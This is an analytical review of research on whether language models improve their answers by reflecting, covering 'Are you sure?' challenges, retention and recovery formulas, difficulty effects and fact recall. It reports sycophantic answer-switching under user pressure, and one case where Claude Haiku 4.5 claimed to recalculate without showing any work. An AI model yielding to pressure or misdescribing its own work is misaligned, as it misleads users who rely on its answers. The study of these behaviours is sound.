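This is good evidence that the wording caused much of the harm, but it does little to show that the model can correct its mistakes, because the neutral prompt produced a net gain of only one question. That prompt helped mostly because the model left more answers unchanged, which also cut the number of helpful changes by more than half. The model did become more selective, changing 10% of its wrong answers and only 1% of its right ones, compared with 26% and 16% under the fault-finding prompt. So GPT-3.5 seems to have had some ability to distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones, but it seldom changed the doubtful ones, and fewer than half of the wrong answers it changed became right.

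The temperature results are less convincing. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the effect of neutral reflection fell from +0.1 points at a temperature of 0 to −1.9 at a temperature of 1, a real trend but much smaller than the effect of the wording. For GPT-4, Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.5 points at a temperature of 0 and changes of half a point or less at every higher setting. But GPT-4's first answers scored only 81% in the zero-temperature run, compared with 84.5% to 86.5% at settings from 0.3 to 1.2. When Liu and colleagues kept those weaker first answers and varied only the temperature of the later steps, reflection still raised the score by 3 to 4.5 points at every setting up to 1.2. The gain apparently came from the unusually poor first answers, not from reflecting at zero temperature.

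Liu and colleagues control for answer keys, since their models had no information about which answers were right. They do not control for extra samples, because they compare three calls with one and include no self-consistency score. Given how much voting raised scores on GSM8K, an average gain of about one point is unlikely to justify two extra calls.

Their results also include a small example of the first-prompt problem. When GPT-3.5 first answered CommonSenseQA without explaining its reasoning, it scored 75.35%, and a review that asked for reasoning before a verdict raised this to 75.92%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92%, without any reflection.

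Liu and colleagues' largest gain, GPT-3.5's rise from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA with the source text in the prompt, needs similar caution. The starting score is suspiciously low. When Li and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 with source text, its answers exactly matched the reference 50.5% of the time, and people judged about 80% of them correct. If many of the first answers in Liu and colleagues' test were right but badly formatted, a second request could have raised the score without correcting any facts. They don't report checking for this.

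### Answers that change under "Are you sure?"

"Are you sure?" is probably the reflection prompt that people type most often, and it can lower accuracy even though it sounds neutral. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) sent it and four other challenges to ten models on seven classification tasks. "Are you sure?" made the models change 27.3% of their answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" made them change 57.3% and lowered accuracy by 22.9 points. Neither challenge gives a reason to doubt the answer, so the difference comes from how strongly the user seems to disagree.

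After the bare question, the models were more likely to change a wrong answer (36.4%) than a right one (24.8%). Accuracy still fell because more of their first answers were right than wrong, and because a wrong answer can be changed to another wrong one when there are several options.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, tested the claim about neutral prompts more strictly. They chose "Are you sure? Think and answer again." as a fair prompt, citing Liu and colleagues, and set the temperature to 0. Their models, including o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, answered 3,270 BoolQ questions. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies they report.

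| BoolQ | First-answer accuracy | Change after "Are you sure?" | Right answers switched | Wrong answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | −4.9 | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | −4.9 | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | −12.1 | 34% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | −20.4 | 59% | 68% |

All of the models lost accuracy, so avoiding both openly negative words and random sampling is not enough to make reflection safe. But they lost it for different reasons. Llama-3.1-8B switched most of its answers, whether they were right or wrong, and ended at 49.2%, about as good as tossing a coin. The two stronger OpenAI models had some ability to find their errors, switching wrong answers at more than twice the rate of right ones, but they still changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

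Zhang and colleagues also estimated Llama-3-8B's most likely answer at each layer of its computation. The estimates after "Are you sure?" were similar to those after "You are wrong." The researchers conclude that the question affects the model like a denial. This fits the model's behaviour, but the similarity would be easier to judge if they had also tested a message that expressed no doubt.

Repeating the original question after "Are you sure? Think and answer again." cut GPT-4o's loss from 4.9 points to 0.5. The repeated question adds no information about the answer, so most of the loss must have come from how the model responded to the prompt. But Llama-3.1-8B still lost 17.2 points when the question was repeated.

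They then trained the models on examples of keeping a right answer after the challenge, using ten examples for the OpenAI models and four for Llama. Afterwards, none of the three trained models switched any right answers on BoolQ. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 4.1 points after the challenge, which means it still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.7 points and corrected about 2% of its wrong answers.

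### Separating yielding from finding an error

When a model corrects a wrong answer after being challenged, it may have checked the answer and found the error, or it may have only taken the challenge as evidence that the answer was wrong. The share of answers that change can't distinguish these cases, though a model that checks would leave a right answer alone.

A fair test can start by comparing how a model responds to a challenge when its answer is right and when it is wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) applied the same challenges, including "Are you sure?", to a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The models abandoned right answers for wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but turned wrong answers into right ones in only 12.5% and 14.0%. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' lack of judgement, because a model that rightly drops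 a wrong answer may still not know the correct one.

A fair test must also measure how often the model changes its answer without being challenged. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay the same question and answer twice, once with a challenge and once with that line deleted, and ask for a new answer each time. They used this control in about 760,000 replays with eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time even with the challenge deleted.

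Those arithmetic problems involve working out whether a number passes a threshold after repeated calculation steps, so Huang and Zhang could check both the answer and whether the reply contained new work. Most of the polite challenges prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to calculate again, raising the share of replies with a fresh calculation from its normal 15% to between 70% and 91%. Roughly nine in ten of those replies ended on the right answer. After a mild challenge that named no alternative, the model's rate of abandoning wrong answers was 65 percentage points higher than its rate of abandoning right ones.

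When a user stated the opposite answer with some confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the user's answer in 98% of its replies that showed no work. Overall, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one printed example, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish Haiku's concessions from Sonnet's corrections.

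Even Sonnet's checking depended on how its earlier answer was presented. Huang and Zhang replaced that answer with a full written calculation containing one planted mistake. Under two challenges that suggested no alternative answer, Sonnet corrected the mistake in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned a correct calculation in only 6% and 4%, so it was finding real errors. But it gave up a wrong answer much less often when the faulty calculation was included than when only the wrong value was shown, so a detailed argument can make a model less likely to correct a mistake.

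A fair test must also control the wording of the challenge. Many tests have the user suggest a particular answer, as in "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 points in tests with three small open models. Huang and Zhang found that the models most easily moved by an opposing opinion on moral questions were not the ones most easily moved by a bare challenge. An opinion opposite to GPT-5-mini's answer raised its rate of switching by 38 points, while a mild challenge with no alternative raised it by only 5. Results from tests that name an answer are therefore weak evidence of what a plain reflection prompt will do.

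Even the instruction that tells a model how to format its answer can affect the result. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the challenge to the original question, one small Qwen model gave in 19 percentage points more often and another gave in 8 points less often. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the comparison used only 36 questions and the wording of the instruction also differed slightly. But the models differed by more than chance would explain, so a single template can favour one model over another.

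A model that never changes its answer would pass any test of whether it yields to pressure, but it would also never correct a mistake. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this trade-off by challenging right answers without evidence and giving the models a reference note when their answers were wrong. On a fact-checking benchmark, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure lowered its rate of yielding by 33 points, but also lowered its rate of correcting itself after reading the note by 54 points. The note makes this a test of outside feedback rather than intrinsic reflection, but the result shows why a high rate of keeping right answers means little unless the test also measures how often the model corrects wrong ones.

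## How first-answer accuracy and question difficulty set the direction

A model that fixes a large share of its wrong answers can still lose accuracy when it reflects. If most of its first answers were right, it may change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The effect of a given retention rate and recovery rate therefore depends on first-answer accuracy.

### The accuracy formula

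Let a be first-answer accuracy. After reflection, the right answers are the ones the model had right and kept, plus the ones it had wrong and fixed:

revised accuracy = a × retention + (1 − a) × recovery

For a fixed set of answers, this follows from counting. Yang and colleagues proved that it also holds for models that answer with some randomness and so have a probability of getting each question right. For each question, they split the probability that the revised answer is right into two cases, one where the first answer was right and one where it was wrong, then averaged over all questions.

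Their 2024 tests, which simply asked the question again, show how the formula works. Llama-3-8B first answered 71.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly. When asked again, it kept 91.7% of its right answers (the retention rate) and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones (the recovery rate), so its accuracy rose to 78.1%. Out of 1,000 such problems, it would spoil 59 of its 710 right answers and fix 130 of its 290 wrong ones.

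GPT-4 Turbo's first answers to the exam questions of MMLU were 84.3% accurate. After reflecting, it kept 88.4% of its right answers (the retention rate) and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones (the recovery rate). For every 1,000 questions, it spoiled about 98 right answers and fixed about 78 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 82.3%. It fixed a larger share of its errors than Llama did on GSM8K, but it had only about half as many to fix.

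### Break-even accuracy

Reflection leaves the score unchanged when harmful and helpful changes are equally common, that is, when a × (1 − retention) = (1 − a) × recovery. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

break-even accuracy = recovery / (recovery + 1 − retention)

With the same two rates, reflection raises a model's accuracy if its first-answer accuracy is below this value and lowers it if its first-answer accuracy is above. The table applies the formula to four results from Yang and colleagues.

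| | First-answer accuracy | Retention | Recovery | Break-even accuracy | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3% | 88.4% | 49.6% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 95.7% | 99.9% | 7.5% | about 99% | 95.9% |

The first-answer accuracy above which reflection does harm varies between models. Qwen2.5-72B fixed very few of its errors, but it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it could gain slightly even from a starting accuracy of 95.7%. A low first-answer accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain. On the hard BBEH problems that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 35% of its first answers right, but that was still above its break-even accuracy of 34%, so reflection lowered its accuracy by half a percentage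 point.

Gains from reflection become much harder to achieve as first-answer accuracy rises. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the condition for a gain as a ratio. At a first-answer accuracy of 75%, the share of wrong answers that the model corrects must be more than 3 times the share of right answers that it spoils. At 95%, the first share must be more than 19 times the second.

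Reitich applies this to the experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix. The published totals don't show how many of them it fixed, but it must have spoiled between 8 right answers, if it fixed none, and 17, if it fixed all nine. Even a model that fixed all nine would have lost accuracy if it had spoiled more than 5% of its right answers.

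*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* shows the same effect in two Llama models that each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B spoiled only 5% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points because it started at 89.3%. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19% of its right answers but gained 25.5 points because it started at 17.4%. That start is suspiciously low, since the older Llama-3-8B scored 71.0% on GSM8K in tests by Yang and colleagues. Many of the first answers were probably cut short or badly formatted rather than miscalculated, so the example illustrates the effect of starting accuracy better than it measures the model's ability to correct itself.

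Recent models also correct some errors and introduce others when they review their answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator invalidate a recommendation based on it. When asked to review their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and 15 new errors, a net gain of only two.

### What happens over repeated rounds

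If a model reflects again, the accuracy from the last round takes the place of a in the formula. Suppose that retention and recovery stay constant. Writing aₜ for accuracy after round t and b for break-even accuracy, the formula becomes

aₜ − b = (retention − recovery) × (aₜ₋₁ − b)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from break-even accuracy by the same factor. Retention is normally higher than recovery, so the factor lies between 0 and 1 and the distance shrinks towards zero. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the factor is 0.468, and predicted accuracy rises from 71.0% to 78.1%, 81.5% and 83.0%, approaching the break-even accuracy of 84.4%. For GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, predicted accuracy falls from 84.3% to 82.3% and 81.5%, approaching 81.0%.

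Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds. They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict the whole accuracy curve, and compared it with the observed one. They did this for two small models, Llama-3-8B and GLM4-9B, on a range of benchmarks, and for eight models on BoolQ. The predicted and observed curves were close, and for Llama-3-8B both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round.

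To test whether starting accuracy matters, researchers replaced Llama-3-8B's own first answers with sets of answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. With repeated reflection, accuracy converged on the same value each time. Even when all the supplied answers were right, accuracy fell to the level the model reached when none were.

The formula also explains why answer-key feedback looks so effective. If the model can never revise a right answer, retention and break-even accuracy are both 100%, and the score keeps rising as long as the model sometimes fixes an error. When Yang and colleagues added an answer key to their experiment, accuracy climbed towards 100%.

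Without an answer key, the break-even accuracy depends on the prompt, because wording changes how often reflection corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In the 2024 tests, the fault-finding prompt, which began "Are you sure?", lowered Llama-3-8B's break-even accuracy on GSM8K from 84% to 68%. The model's first-answer accuracy was 71%, so reflection went from raising its accuracy to lowering it.

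The evidence for constant rates is good but limited. Yang and colleagues judged the match from graphs and did not report the size of the errors. The recovery rate would also probably fall over time, because the wrong answers left after each round should come increasingly from questions the model can't answer. And in their procedure, the model saw only its latest answer, whereas in a chat it sees the whole conversation. So the theory may not apply to a user who keeps asking the same question, or to the repeated rounds of reflection in which GPT-3.5 lost about eight points on HotpotQA.

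### Why the rates do not carry over to other questions

The two rates that determine a model's break-even accuracy depend on the questions as well as the model, so a change in difficulty can shift both first-answer accuracy and break-even accuracy. A break-even accuracy measured on one task may therefore not predict the effect of reflection on a new one.

Reitich tested how large the resulting errors can be. A Mistral model solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then solved them again, this time seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. The feedback came from outside the model, but the same formula applies. Reitich estimated the two rates from two sets of problems and used them to predict Mistral's revised accuracy on a third. When the third set had the same mix of levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When it contained only one level, the error rose to 7.1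 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points.

A model can also have a recovery rate well above zero without identifying any of its errors. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 500 hard ones, so its first-answer accuracy is 60%. When asked to reflect, it ignores its earlier answers and answers again from scratch. On average, 75% of its right answers will be right again, and 37.5% of its wrong ones will now be right. Its accuracy will stay at 60%, its break-even accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the recovery rate would wrongly conclude that the model had found and fixed more than a third of its errors.

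In this example, the model's chance of success on each question determines what happens to its answer. Researchers can estimate that chance by collecting several independent answers to each question, as Li and colleagues did with HotpotQA.

### Response accuracy and difficulty on HotpotQA

To find out why reflection lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on HotpotQA, Li and colleagues grouped the questions in two ways, by response accuracy (the share of the model's independent answers to a question that were right) and by the benchmark's label of easy, medium or hard. They describe these labels as human judgements of difficulty, but "easy" mostly means that one passage is enough to answer the question, and the results of a 2018 question-answering system separate medium from hard.

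With four answers per question, the results were as follows:

- On easy questions, reflection helped only when most but not all of the answers were wrong. Otherwise it made little difference or did harm.
- On medium questions, it helped when most or all of the answers were wrong, and often did harm when at least half were right. The exception was questions with three right answers out of four.
- On hard questions, it helped at every level except when all four answers were already right.

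GPT-3.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so all four of its answers must have been right on a large share of them. Reflection did harm on those questions in every difficulty group, which accounts for much of the overall loss in accuracy. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern.

The breakdown has two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 rarely gave mostly wrong answers to easy questions, so some groups were probably small, which may explain the exception among the medium questions. Luck also partly determines which questions fall into the groups at the two ends. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, it will give four right answers in a row 41% of the time, but a fifth answer will still be wrong one time in five. Any method that produces a new answer will therefore look harmful in the top group when compared with the original four answers. The candidates-only control is a fairer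 comparison because it starts from the same four answers.

### Planting wrong answers with altered texts

To get more wrong answers to easy questions, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write ten false versions of the passages needed for each question, changing one sentence in each. The model then answered the question from the false versions, and the researchers paired those answers with the original question and the true passages. They chose this over writing wrong answers themselves because the mistakes would still be ones the model makes naturally.

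Li and colleagues again use the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife as their example. In one false version Peggy Seeger is a British pop singer, and in another she is a French jazz singer, so the model should answer "British" or "French". In other versions she is an American country singer or rapper, which leaves the right answer unchanged. By mixing answers from these versions with ordinary ones, they obtained ten candidates per question and a much wider spread of response accuracy at each level of difficulty.

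Reflection helped when few of the candidate answers were right and hurt when many were. It stopped helping when response accuracy reached about 20% on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

One detail of the method is unclear and could affect these figures. According to the main text, GPT-3.5 reflected on the planted answers with the original passages in view. According to the appendix, it wrote both the answers and the critiques from the altered passages. If the appendix is right, GPT-3.5 critiqued the answer "French" using a passage that said Seeger was French. The passage would have supported the planted answer, and the figures would understate how useful reflection is.

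### Following the majority less often

Li and colleagues also measured how often GPT-3.5's final answer matched the majority of its ten candidates. Without critiques, it usually did, especially when nearly all the candidates were right or nearly all were wrong. With critiques, it matched the majority less often, however many candidates were right. They take this as a sign of "more sophisticated decision strategies", even though it sometimes lowered accuracy.

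A simpler possible explanation is that critiques make the model follow the majority less often, which would raise accuracy when response accuracy is low and lower it when response accuracy is high. This would happen even if the model had no idea which answer was right. Suppose that eight of ten candidates are right and the other two share the same wrong answer. A model that picks the majority answer 95% of the time, and the minority answer otherwise, will be right 95% of the time. If critiques make it follow the majority only 80% of the time, its accuracy falls to 80%. If instead eight candidates share a wrong answer and two are right, the same change raises accuracy from 5% to 20%.

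Reitich observed a similar effect in an experiment without critiques. Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, and a Qwen model chose among them. When the answers appeared in their original order, the Qwen model chose Llama's first answer 79% of the time. It tended to pick whatever came first, so after Reitich shuffled the order, it chose Llama's first answer only 28% of the time. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.3% on the 81 problems where the answers differed but none was better than Llama's first. It rose from 46.4% to 64.3% on the 28 problems where Llama's first answer was wrong but another was right. Shuffling weakened the Qwen model's preference for Llama's first answer without giving any information about which answer was right, so it helped or hurt depending on whether that first answer was right.

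To show that critiques improve a model's judgement, an experiment would have to find that they make it abandon wrong majority answers more often than right ones. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison, but one result suggests that reflection does more than help the model choose among its existing answers. On medium questions, reflection helped even when most or all of the original four answers were wrong, and on hard questions it helped when all four were wrong. When none of the original answers was right, the model must have produced a new one.

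Mixtral's results are also hard to explain by majority-following alone. Critiques barely changed how often it followed the majority, but reflection still did harm in most groups in the test with planted answers.

### Why the turning point moves with difficulty

Majority-following alone doesn't explain why the turning point was only 30% for medium questions and 20% for easy ones. If it were the whole explanation, reflection should stop helping once the right answer becomes the most common candidate, whatever the difficulty label. When there is only one plausible wrong answer, that happens at 50%, which matches the result for hard questions.

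One possible reason is that the wrong answers were more varied on easier questions. If three of ten candidates give the correct answer, "American", and the other seven are spread over British, French, Chinese and Australian, "American" can be the most common answer at a response accuracy of only 30%. A model that chooses the most common answer less often would then do worse at that accuracy. This could explain the whole shift only if wrong answers to hard questions agree with one another more often.

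Another possibility is that critiques had less to add on easy questions. GPT-3.5 had the true passages in its context when it gave its final answer. If a question needs only one passage, the model can probably reject a planted wrong answer by rereading that passage, with or without a critique. It would fail more often on hard questions, leaving more errors for critiques to fix.

Li and colleagues do not test either explanation. Testing the first would require counting how often the wrong candidates agreed, and testing the second would require comparing the accuracy of the candidates-only control across the difficulty groups. Until someone runs these tests, the three turning points are best read as results for GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, not as thresholds for other models or benchmarks.

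A small result from Reitich also suggests that a second look doesn't always help on harder questions. In another test on GSM8K, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each problem and a Qwen model chose one. The 134 longest problems, with six or more sentences, had the lowest first-answer accuracy, at 54%. They were also the only group in which Qwen's choice lowered accuracy. The drop was only three problems, and Reitich chose to group by sentence count after trying six features, so the evidence is weak. But it fits the formula, since harder questions leave more errors to fix but can also make each one harder to fix.

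### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

Stronger models start with higher accuracy, which makes it harder for them to gain from reflection. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that their remaining errors are also harder to repair.

Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to check and correct its wrong solutions. The strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected a smaller share of its wrong solutions than the other two did. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate.

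| | First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers | Repaired | Recovery rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% | 20–34% |

The intervals overlap widely, and three more repairs would have put DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The difference was much larger when Li allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again. GPT-3.5 then repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, but DeepSeek only 20%. These figures may overstate how well the weaker models did, because Li measured the highest rate reached over the rounds, which may be higher than the final rate.

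Li's explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is that weaker models make more calculation errors, which they can catch by rechecking, while stronger models' errors mostly come from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly about it. A model that misreads a question may well misread it again. In Li's data, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

The idea is plausible, but these percentages give it little support. The models classified their own errors, so a model that had misunderstood a problem would have had to recognise the misunderstanding to classify the error correctly. The sample also seems tiny. No whole number of errors out of 30 rounds to 22%, and DeepSeek's three percentages (44, 33 and 22) match 4, 3 and 2 errors out of nine.

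Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a small and a large model from each of three families on six benchmarks, which allows a broader check of whether stronger models' errors are generally harder to correct. If they are, the larger model in each family should usually have the lower recovery rate.

| | Small model's recovery on GSM8K | Large model's recovery on GSM8K | Benchmarks where the large model recovered more |
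|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 44.9% | 48.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) | 14.5% | 7.5% | 1 of 6 |
| DeepSeek (7B and 67B) | 5.6% | 3.7% | 4 of 6 |

The larger model had the higher recovery rate in 10 of the 18 comparisons, so stronger models do not consistently repair a smaller share of their errors. Model family seems to matter more than size. On GSM8K, both Llama models had recovery rates at least three times those of the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

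First-answer accuracy influences the direction more than Li's three recovery rates do, even if those rates are accurate. Li asked the models to correct only their wrong solutions, so the experiment gives no retention rates, but its counts show how many right answers each model could lose before its overall accuracy fell. GPT-3.5's 45 repairs would offset the loss of up to 45 of its 332 right answers, or 14%. DeepSeek's 5 repairs would offset the loss of only 5 of its 470, or 1%. At GPT-3.5's recovery rate, DeepSeek would have made 8 repairs, and the limit would still have been below 2%.

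## Misconceptions, recalled facts and chains of facts

First-answer accuracy limits how much reflection can help, but whether the model knows enough to correct a wrong factual answer depends on why it made the error. It may repeat a popular misconception even though it has also learned the truth. It may fail to recall a fact it has learned, or it may never have learned the fact. On a multi-hop question, it may know every fact it needs but combine them incorrectly.

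### Correct facts behind false first answers

Models can contradict facts they have learned. In an example from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton first when asked for politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then writes a final answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 65B with 56 requests to list people of a given profession born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names correctly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because it is easier to say where a named person was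 born than to think of people who fit a description. Still, the model had often stored the fact that would have ruled out a wrong name.

The method worked better when the draft was not in the model's context while it answered the checking questions. In the lists, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% with the draft in context and to 36% without it. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat false statements already in its context. An ordinary reflection prompt keeps the first answer in context, so it would probably improve accuracy less.

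Much of the improvement on the lists came from deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On 418 closed-book questions with multi-part answers, the model also found answers it had missed, which raised the share of reference answers it produced from 38% to 46%. The share of its own answers that were right rose from 40% to 50%. The comparison was with one ordinary answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls to the model.

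This is only indirect evidence about misconceptions. A wrong name on a list may be just a plausible guess, but the model has probably seen a misconception stated many times and could repeat it when answering a checking question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that yes-or-no checks worked less well than open ones, and that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" may therefore be a worse check than "What does cracking your knuckles do?"

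*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests why reflection might expose a common misconception. The probability that a model gave to a whole free-form answer was a poor guide to the answer's quality, and better answers sometimes had lower probabilities. Asking the model to evaluate its answer gave a more reliable guide. A common misconception is probable text, so a model may produce it first and still judge it false when asked.

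This could explain the TruthfulQA gain in Li and colleagues' experiment. It is compatible with their suggestion that fewer first answers were good on that benchmark, since the model could use a stored fact to correct a bad one.

### Does reflection just make answers more cautious?

Critiques may also have raised GPT-3.5's scores by making its answers more cautious. An empty answer such as "I have no comment" usually resembles neither the preferred reference nor the undesired one, so it should score better than a clearly false answer and worse than a clearly true one. Li and colleagues did not measure how informative the revised answers were, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from caution.

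*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Eleven models answered the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA under two conditions. In one, they reasoned step by step and always had to choose an option. In the other, they listed the information needed to answer, rated their confidence in each item, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. The models made this assessment before answering, so the experiment tests caution rather than reflection.

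| Average over 11 models | Always answering | Answering only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Wrong answers | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Questions declined | 0% | 12.3% |

Caution reduced wrong answers by 4.2 points, but it also reduced right answers by 8.2 points. The models showed some judgement about when to decline. In the other condition, they had answered 31% of the declined questions wrongly, compared with 13% of all questions. But they had answered the other 69% of these declined questions correctly. The exact figures are somewhat suspect, because a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 89.1% when it always had to answer, almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 89.5%.

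Sun's test of Llama 3 8B is a better check on whether caution explains the gains from reflection, because empty answers did not count as good. But the judges disagreed about whether reflection had helped. Reflection may sometimes lead a model to replace a misconception with the truth, but how much it helps is uncertain, and caution may account for part of the older TruthfulQA gain.

### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

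*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows that models often fail to produce facts they have stored. Reflection may therefore help a model recall an isolated fact, such as the year someone won an award, though a model that hasn't stored the fact can only guess.

They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to pass four ordinary questions, two of which reversed the direction. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

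GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking (writing out reasoning before the answer) they failed this test of knowledge for roughly a quarter to a third of them. The test was strict, since a model failed if it missed any of the four questions. Thinking let models trained to do it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

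Models also recognised some answers that they had trouble producing. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder for models than direct ones. This gives some support to the idea behind reflection, that a model can judge an answer it would not have produced unaided.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts that need no working out. One reason is that the model does more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), after which the benefit shrank.

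The content of the reasoning helps too, because related facts can lead the model to the one it needs. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned first and listed the kings in order. The researchers then removed the statement naming the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with its reasoning turned off, and it still answered correctly.

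But a model can also invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini's reasoning. When all of them were true, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

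A critique is also text that the model writes before answering again, so it could help or mislead in the same ways, but neither study tested this. Both compared thinking before the first answer with no thinking at all, so the gains they found may not apply to a model that has already reasoned about the question.

### Fourteen reasoning models

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested the effect of having reasoning models reason more. They gave 14 models, all from 2025, closed-book questions from three benchmarks. SimpleQA's questions are about single facts, such as who received a particular award in 2010. FACTS Parametric's questions reflect what people commonly want to know. FRAMES has more complex questions that often require several facts.

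Depending on the model, the researchers increased the amount of reasoning by raising an effort setting, allowing more tokens, or adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions under that instruction, so the researchers prompted those two models without it.

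More reasoning rarely raised accuracy consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy on any benchmark. The two Gemini 2.5 models were the main exceptions. On SimpleQA, both gained over 6 points when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. The 256-token budget often cut their reasoning short.

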